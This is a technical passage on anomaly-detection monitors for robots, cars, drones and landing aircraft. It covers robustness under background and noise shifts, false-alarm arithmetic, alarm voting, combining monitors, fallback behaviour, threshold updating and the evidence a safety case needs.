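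| Detector | As in training | New background | New lighting | New viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 75.2% | 74.1% | 74.6% | 60.1% |
| Reverse Distillation | 82.4% | 84.3% | 85.5% | 71.9% |
| MMR | 85.6% | 84.4% | 88.8% | 79.9% |
| MiniMaxAD | 86.3% | 89.0% | 85.9% | 86.9% |

Only new viewpoints lower the AUROC in this table enough to cause concern. New backgrounds and lighting hardly lower it, and sometimes it is higher than in the training conditions. In the measurements behind NFAD, however, new backgrounds and lighting raised the typical score of an intact blade about twice as much as new viewpoints did. The changes that barely affect the ranking may therefore cause the most false alarms at a fixed threshold. The two sets of results come from different detectors, so they can't confirm this, but they are a reason to run the test with a fixed threshold.

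Diaz-Bone and colleagues also altered MVTec AD by cutting out the objects and placing them on randomly chosen textures. The objects, defects and division into training and test images stayed the same, so this isolates the effect of the background much better than comparing two datasets. The table shows percentages averaged over ten kinds of object, but Diaz-Bone and colleagues do not name the measure.

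| Detector | Original background | Textured background | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Flow | 98.1% | 96.3% | 1.8 |
| PaDiM | 96.9% | 88.3% | 8.6 |
| PatchCore | 98.2% | 89.1% | 9.1 |
| FRE | 97.3% | 80.8% | 16.5 |
| Reverse Distillation | 97.4% | 80.9% | 16.5 |
| MMR | 97.2% | 80.5% | 16.8 |

On the original images, all six detectors are within 1.3 points of one another and PatchCore is narrowly the best, but on textured backgrounds U-Flow leads by more than seven points. Testing only one kind of background can also be misleading. New backgrounds lowered MMR's AUROC on the engine blades by only about a point, but here it lost more than any other detector.

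The description of the experiment leaves it unclear whether the training images also had the new backgrounds, which affects how to interpret the losses. If the detectors had trained only on the original backgrounds, the losses measure their reaction to something unfamiliar, and a builder could try adding more backgrounds to the training set. If they had trained on random textures, the losses measure how poorly they learn to ignore a background that keeps changing, and adding backgrounds had already failed.

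Diaz-Bone and colleagues propose removing the background from the detector's map of suspicious areas. They use a segmentation model, which outlines objects, with one to five example outlines. They did not use the method for transistors because it conflicts with what they call logical defects. If a component is missing, for example, the evidence may be in the background that the method removes.

### Useless columns in tables

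In ADBench, Han and colleagues tested detectors on tabular data with irrelevant features. They added columns of random numbers, up to 50% of all input columns, with each column's values drawn uniformly from the range of a randomly chosen real column. The AUROC of unsupervised and semi-supervised detectors fell by as much as 10%, while even the worst supervised detector lost no more than 5%. Supervised detectors lose less because they can learn from labels which columns to ignore.

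These columns are part of the dataset, so they are present in training as well as in use, unlike noise from a sensor that degrades after installation. In the Gaussian example, suppose that useless columns add independent variation with a standard deviation of 1 to every score. A builder who sets the threshold with these columns present still gets 1% false alarms, but the threshold is higher and the detector misses more anomalies. The detection rate falls from 75% to 42%, and the AUROC falls from 98.3% to 93.3%.

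The ADBench result is also weak evidence about deep detectors. Most of its 14 unsupervised methods are not neural networks, and Han and colleagues found that two neural methods, DeepSVDD and DAGMM, did surprisingly badly even without added columns. They used each method's default settings and suggest that deep methods are harder to tune without labels.

A neural network may even create irrelevant features itself. In *Understanding the limitations of self-supervised learning for tabular anomaly detection*, Mai, Davies and Griffin (2023) trained networks on self-supervised tasks, where the answers come from the data, such as identifying which columns of a record had been replaced. They then gave the networks' features to standard detectors such as nearest neighbours, using 26 datasets with only normal records in the training sets. The detectors worked no better with these features than with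 the original columns. Mai and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant features that the networks introduce, and report that using only part of the learned features restored performance.

Anyone testing a deep detector on tabular data should also run a nearest-neighbour detector on the original columns as a baseline. To imitate a sensor that deteriorates in service, the tester trains both detectors and sets their thresholds on clean data, then adds noise or missing values to one column at a time in the test records only. If the deep detector gives more false alarms than the baseline and detects no more anomalies, there is little reason to use it.

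## Connecting the score to an action in a running system

A running system produces many scores an hour, and a person or an automated system must act on the alarms. Whether a false alarm rate is tolerable therefore depends on the frame rate, how rare real hazards are, and what each alarm triggers.

### Alarms per hour

A camera that takes 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the monitor raises about 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. In the linear example with 784 pixels, noise of 0.03 raised the rate to 27%, or about 9,700 false alarms an hour.

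Suppose that one frame in 10,000 shows something truly novel and that the monitor flags 90% of those frames. If π is the share of novel frames, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

At the clean false alarm rate, 0.9% of alarms are real, and at the noisy rate, 0.03% are. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.009%, or about three false alarms an hour.

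If every alarm stops the machine, a rate of 1% makes the machine useless. If the alarms alert a person instead, that person will probably soon ignore them, including the three or so real ones each hour. Under the rule used earlier to write the specification, acting on every alarm is justified only if an unflagged novelty does at least 110 times as much harm as a needless action, or 3,000 times as much under the noise. A weak alarm can therefore justify a minor action, such as saving the frame or slowing down a little, even when it can't justify an emergency stop.

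Corruption that lowers the score is harder to notice. In the Gaussian example, haze cut the detection rate from 75% to 9% and false alarms to almost none, so an operator would rarely see an alarm. But a monitor set to a 1% false-alarm rate should flag about 60 frames every ten minutes, so ten minutes without any flags suggests a fault. A builder can easily check for this by counting single-frame alarms, even when the system doesn't act on them. The check needs a longer period if alarms tend to come in clusters.

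### Waiting for several alarms

Most systems can wait a few frames before acting. Suppose a system decides once a second and acts only if at least 5 of the last 10 frames exceeded the threshold. The table gives the number of false alarms in two extreme cases, one where the frames are independent and one where they are so alike that either all ten exceed the threshold or none does.

| False alarm rate per frame | Every frame counts | 5 of 10, independent | 5 of 10, identical |
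|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (clean) | 360 an hour | 1 in 11,500 hours | 36 an hour |
| 27% (mild noise) | 9,720 an hour | 370 an hour | 970 an hour |

If frames are independent, voting nearly eliminates false alarms on clean images, but under mild noise about one window in ten still triggers an action. In real video, frames are partly correlated. A scene that scores just below the threshold keeps doing so while the camera is pointed at it. Noise differs from frame to frame, but its average effect on the score stays the same, so alarms persist as long as the corruption does.

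Averaging the scores, as SelfOracle does, has the same weakness. In the linear example, an average over ten independent frames varies much less than a single score, so recalibrating the threshold for averages can lower it from 8.45 to about 7.8. Noise of 0.03 would then trigger the alarm almost every time, instead of 27% of the time. If the threshold stays at 8.45, the same noise triggers the alarm only about 3% of the time, but the alarm also misses more small anomalies.

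Voting also delays the action. Five frames take half a second, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 14 metres, and a hazard visible in fewer than five frames cannot trigger the action. If the frames are independent, requiring 5 detections in 10 frames raises a good detector's rate from 90% per frame to almost 100% per window, but lowers a poor detector's rate from 30% to 15%.

Sateesan and Dushku use voting in TERMon to find persistent faults, such as damaged weights. They calculate that if two of the last three images must be flagged, a healthy classifier triggers the alarm in 0.032% of windows, or about 11 windows an hour at ten images a second. Requiring four of six reduces this to one false alarm in 9.2 million images, or about 11 days at the same speed, but slows detection. For the harmful fault that TERMon flagged least often, the chance of an alarm within twelve images falls from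 at least 99% to 93.6%. Both calculations assume independent images, and Sateesan and Dushku say a real deployment needs tests on clean images in their original order.

Voting might also distinguish a lasting change in the input from a brief one, even when single images rarely raise the alarm. TERMon flagged only 13.6% of house-number images, but in a steady stream of them about 5% of three-image windows would trigger the alarm, far more than in normal operation. However, TERMon also flagged 15.3% of severely foggy images, so the same vote would react to lasting fog at least as quickly and couldn't distinguish it from a new subject.

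SelfOracle's results show how long false alarms can last. Stocco and colleagues counted an unbroken run of false alarms as one, because the first alarm would already have started the recovery. They calculated their false alarm rate of 12% in altered weather and light this way. Another autoencoder they tested raised no alarms at the stricter setting, so its results show the total number of windows in which the car drove acceptably, 16,242. The variational autoencoder was silent in only 7,622 of them. If they left out only the repeated alarms, as they describe, the alarm was on during about 53% of these windows. The runs would have lasted about 25 seconds on average, which is plausible because the simulated weather and light took a minute to change.

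Even with each run counted once, only 28% of the alarms came before a crash or a departure from the road. That share would be much lower in ordinary traffic, where such events are far rarer than in these simulations, in which about one window in 32 preceded one. The paper's introduction reports a 77% detection rate alongside a 1% false alarm rate in nominal driving, but the 77% comes from the setting for a 5% false alarm rate. At the 1% setting, the variational autoencoder had a detection rate of 56%, with false alarm rates of 0.2% in nominal driving and 5.2% in altered conditions.

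### Separating a bad sensor from a new scene

Hodge and colleagues point out that a car may need to treat a blurred road sign differently from a sign it has never seen. The blurred sign calls for a clearer view, perhaps from another camera, while the new sign calls for caution now and more training data later. An anomaly score alone can't distinguish the two cases, because both can raise it by the same amount.

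An anomaly score may respond mainly to sensor defects, in which case a robot that relied on it would react more reliably to a dirty lens than to a person. Mantegazza and colleagues tested a whole-frame autoencoder on a ground robot in university corridors. It ranked camera defects, such as a dirty lens or an extreme tilt, above normal frames with an AUROC of 100%, but for people in the corridor the AUROC was only 67%.

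A separate sensor check can supply the missing information. It might estimate the noise in flat parts of the image, measure sharpness and contrast, or read the camera's gain setting. The system can then combine the result with the anomaly score.

| Anomaly score | Sensor check | Likely meaning | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Good | Familiar scene | Continue |
| High | Good | Novel scene | Slow down, ask for help, save the frame |
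| High | Degraded | Noise may explain the score | Correct the score for noise, or change sensor |
| Low | Degraded | Haze may be hiding an anomaly | Treat the low score as missing, and change sensor or slow down |

The last row is the easiest to overlook because no alarm goes off. A low score is evidence that no anomaly is present only if the image was clear enough to show one.

The out-of-distribution monitor in the landing study by Dario and colleagues is a check of this kind. Without using a neural network, it measures the brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges in each image, and flags the image if any of these is extreme relative to the training set. Under the mildest Gaussian noise in the study, it flagged 99.8% of images, although the runway detector handled 68% of them correctly. The monitor therefore detects noise very well, but its flag is a poor reason to discard the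 runway's position. A system could instead use the same measurements to select a threshold for noisy images, or to warn the crew that the camera is deteriorating.

The check also missed moderate frosted blur. It flagged 19% of the blurred images, the same share as for unaltered ones, while the runway detector's error rate rose from 20% to 39%. A sensor check therefore needs a measure that responds to each fault the builder expects. Such a check also has trouble distinguishing mist in the air from condensation on the lens. The mist may itself be the hazard, so the system may need a second sensor to tell them apart.

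### Combining monitors on a landing aircraft

When a system acts on an alarm from either of two monitors, and each detects 80% of hazards, the two together detect 96% if their misses are independent. If they miss the same hazards, the second adds nothing. Using both also raises the false alarm rate, from 1% for each monitor to almost 2% for the pair if their false alarms are independent.

Dario and colleagues combined three monitors. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the design domain, and the second is the check of four image properties. For each rectangle in which the runway detector reports a runway, the third checks whether the detector's internal features behind it lie within ranges learned from correct detections. The runway detector made an error in 20% of 2,212 simulated images. Dario and colleagues give their results as shares of all images,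 which the table converts into rates.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct images rejected | Share of rejected images with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design domain | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Internal features | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, and the figures support this. Together the three caught 48% of errors, close to the 51% or so expected if they had caught errors independently. But two of the monitors score barely above 20% in the last column, which is what rejecting images at random would give. Adding those two catches more errors mostly because it rejects more images. Monitors that fail on different inputs are useful only if each one does clearly better than chance.

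This judgement is a little harsh, because the design-domain monitor is meant to enforce a rule, not to predict errors. But a system that rejects 39% of its correct results is not much use to a pilot, and Dario and colleagues themselves consider its availability too low for safety-critical use.

The monitor of internal features no longer helps when images are corrupted. The next table compares it with the check of image properties. Each cell gives the share of errors caught, followed by the share of correct images rejected.

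| Corruption | Detector's error rate | Image properties | Internal features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, mild | 32% | 100% / 99.7% | 12% / 17% |
| Gaussian noise, strong | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |
| Frosted blur, moderate | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |

In strong noise, the monitor of internal features rejected nearly half of the correct images and let almost all the errors through. A likely reason is that the detector often missed the runway altogether, leaving no reported rectangle for the monitor to examine. It might help to raise the alarm whenever the detector finds no runway, since the design domain guarantees that one is in view.

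The combination performed worse on frosted blur because both monitors missed most of the errors. Together they caught 29% of the errors and rejected 35% of the correct images.

Running one type of detector at several scales leaves similar gaps. The whole-frame and patch autoencoders of Mantegazza and colleagues detected different anomalies well, but no version had an AUROC above 55% for screws on the floor or above 60% for hanging cables. Combining all four would do little to help detect either hazard.

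Monitors that share a camera can also fail together, since noise in the frame reaches all of them. A noisy camera cannot affect the design-domain monitor in the landing study, however. Sharing a network causes a similar problem. Hodge and colleagues distinguish detectors built into the model they check from those that run a separate algorithm around it. Built-in detectors need less computation, but their performance depends closely on that model.

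### Predicting failures in driving

*DeepGuard* (2021) kept SelfOracle's basic design, an autoencoder trained on normal driving. Some later driving monitors instead learn from examples of failure. This fits the error specification more directly but requires recordings or simulations of failures.

Such a monitor may not need access to the internal features of the network it guards. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* compared monitors with and without this access. For a network that draws lane maps, a monitor trained on the internal features predicted large errors with an AUROC of 78.0%, while one that used only the network's output reached 82.5%. For a planner, the AUROC was 86.8% with internal features and 92.4% with the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path. A builder should therefore try the simpler signals before adding a monitor of internal features.

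In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) predict collisions from how a driving system's modules interact over time. They tested the monitor on Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator. They report that it raised the per-frame detection rate by up to 37.8 percentage points at a false alarm rate of 5%. At ten frames a second, that false alarm rate still means 1,800 false alarms an hour, so the monitor would need voting or a very mild response.

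The median warning came 2.8 to 4.2 seconds before the collision. At 50 km/h, a car covers 39 metres in 2.8 seconds. Half of the warnings come later than the median, so the car needs a fallback that works in less time. A vote that takes half a second noticeably reduces the time left for that fallback.

### Choosing the fallback

The drone that motivated the work of Mantegazza and colleagues inspects aqueduct tunnels several kilometres long, without a connection to its operators. If it detects an anomaly, it abandons the mission and flies back to the entrance. The operators then look at the recorded frames. If the anomaly is harmless, they can set the system to ignore it in future and send the drone out again. A false alarm therefore wastes one flight, but in a crash the operators would lose the drone and the information about what caused it.

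A false alarm makes the drone turn back, so the false alarm rate must be low. For 95% of ten-minute flights to finish without one, a monitor that decides once a second can raise a false alarm in at most about one decision in 11,700. On clean images, requiring 5 of 10 frames to agree before raising an alarm easily meets this limit if the frames are independent. If neighbouring frames are identical, almost no flight finishes. Under mild noise, the drone would turn back after about ten seconds on average, even with independent frames. A builder who knows only the false alarm rate per frame can't tell which of these will happen.

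In a demonstration flight in the factory, the drone detected a long stretch of mist and then the signalling tape. But the same whole-frame detector did no better than chance on the tape across the full test set, so one successful flight is weak evidence that it will detect tape on other flights.

The fallback must also work in the conditions that trigger it. Mantegazza and colleagues note that dust stirred up by the rotors interferes with the drone's visual estimate of its position. If dust sets off the alarm, a return flight that relies on the same camera may be as dangerous as continuing. A car that stops when fog obscures its camera's view may block the traffic behind it. Builders should choose a fallback that doesn't depend on the failed sensor, and test it from the moment of the alarm.

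A system can also respond in stages. It might save the frame after one alarm, slow down after a short run of alarms, and stop or hand over control only when the run continues or another sensor confirms the hazard. The mild early responses limit the harm from false alarms, and slowing down gives the system more time to collect evidence before it has to decide whether to stop or hand over control. Hodge and colleagues recommend planning these responses before deployment, along with the steps for assessing an alarm and correcting its cause.

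### Updating the threshold during operation

As lenses age and seasons change, a threshold that worked in the first month may cause false alarms in the sixth. One remedy is to recalculate it regularly, for example so that 1% of the last hour's frames exceed it. In the linear example, noise of 0.05 would at first set off the alarm on 98% of frames. After an hour of this noise, the threshold would rise from 8.45 to about 10.6 and the false alarm rate would return to 1%.

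The update would adapt to a real hazard in the same way. If smoke filled a tunnel for an hour, the monitor would begin to score smoke as normal. A conformal threshold recalculated from the same unlabelled frames would have this problem too, because its guarantee requires calibration data from normal conditions.

Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, avoid the problem by using outcomes. Their monitor watches robots that carry out spoken or written instructions, and tries to predict whether the current attempt will fail. Afterwards it learns whether the attempt succeeded. Only an alarm during a successful attempt is false, so the threshold τ moves only after successes:

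τ ← τ + η(A − α).

Here A is 1 if the alarm went off and 0 if it didn't, α is the allowed false alarm rate, and η is the step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. These steps balance when one success in ten sets off the alarm.

In simulation, this rule kept the false alarm rate near its target under most changes of conditions. Jadhav and colleagues point out that updating the threshold after every attempt would target the rate of all alarms instead of false alarms, because correct alarms would also raise the threshold. If a third of attempts fail and the alarm may go off in only 10% of all attempts, it can catch at most 30% of the failures.

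Under this rule, the false alarm rate over the first N successes stays within 21/N of the target, or about two percentage points after 1,000 successes. The bound holds even if conditions change, but it applies only to the average over the whole period, so the rate can be far off target for a week without breaking it. The bound also doesn't guarantee any level of detection. In the simulations, the false alarm rate moved away from the target when two changes happened at once.

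A new threshold also can't fix a score that ranks inputs badly. On recordings of real robot arms, the original monitor's AUROC fell to 53.6% after the task or the robot's control model changed. Jadhav and colleagues raised it to 65.6% by refitting the monitor's last layer after each attempt, but the monitor still often ranks a successful attempt above a failed one.

A novelty monitor seldom gets such quick feedback on whether an alarm was right. The tunnel drone's operators can provide that feedback by reviewing the recorded frames after each mission. A builder can then raise the threshold only in response to frames confirmed as harmless, cap it, and keep the original monitor running to show how far the new one has drifted. Builders can also look for the monitor's mistakes in a simulator, where the outcome is known. Cheng and colleagues search for driving situations similar to those the monitor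 got wrong and retrain it on them. On dangerous situations the monitor had missed, this improved the F1 score by up to 13.2 points more than other ways of choosing the simulations.

### Evidence for a safety case

Hodge and colleagues want a detector's requirements to be measurable, such as a stated false alarm rate at a given detection rate. They also warn against treating such a figure as a measure of safety. A system that is right 99% of the time may still cause serious harm in the remaining 1%, and an unfamiliar input isn't necessarily dangerous. The safety case therefore has to connect the detector's figures to what the whole system does.

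| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The alarm seldom interrupts normal operation | Alarm counts on complete recordings in their original order, for each expected condition |
| The alarm comes early enough | Detection rates and warning times for known hazards, with clean and degraded sensors |
| The fallback reduces the danger | Trials of the manoeuvre that start in the conditions that trigger it |
| The monitors do not fail together | Tests that disable or corrupt one sensor or network at a time |
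| The evidence still applies | Records of alarms and conditions in service, and new tests after each change |

To show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur less than once in 100 hours, a tester needs about 300 hours of normal operation with no false alarms. At the same confidence, showing a detection rate above 90% takes 29 separate hazards with no misses, and a rate above 99% takes 299. A hundred frames of the same puddle count as little more than one hazard. If these rates must hold separately in rain, at night and with a noisy camera, the tester needs this much data for each condition.

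The share of alarms that are real also depends on how often hazards occur, which may be unknown before deployment. Hodge and colleagues describe estimating how often a system will leave the conditions it was designed for, and how it will perform there, as an unsolved problem. A builder can calculate the share for several plausible hazard frequencies, then replace those guesses with counts from a supervised trial.

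Hodge and colleagues also ask for testers independent of the developers and a safety case that is kept up to date throughout the system's life. If alarms reveal a lasting change in the surroundings, engineers may have to revise the design domain, retrain the model and the detector, and repeat the tests. Automatic updates make this harder because the detector in service gradually becomes different from the one the testers approved.

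Regulators' definitions affect which alarms the safety case must justify. Dario and colleagues cite 2024 guidance from EASA, the European aviation safety agency, which defines the design domain by the conditions in which a machine-learning component should work as intended, including place and time of day. Such guidance changes, and research papers may quote an older version, so builders have to take the binding requirements for aircraft, cars or products sold in the EU from the current texts.
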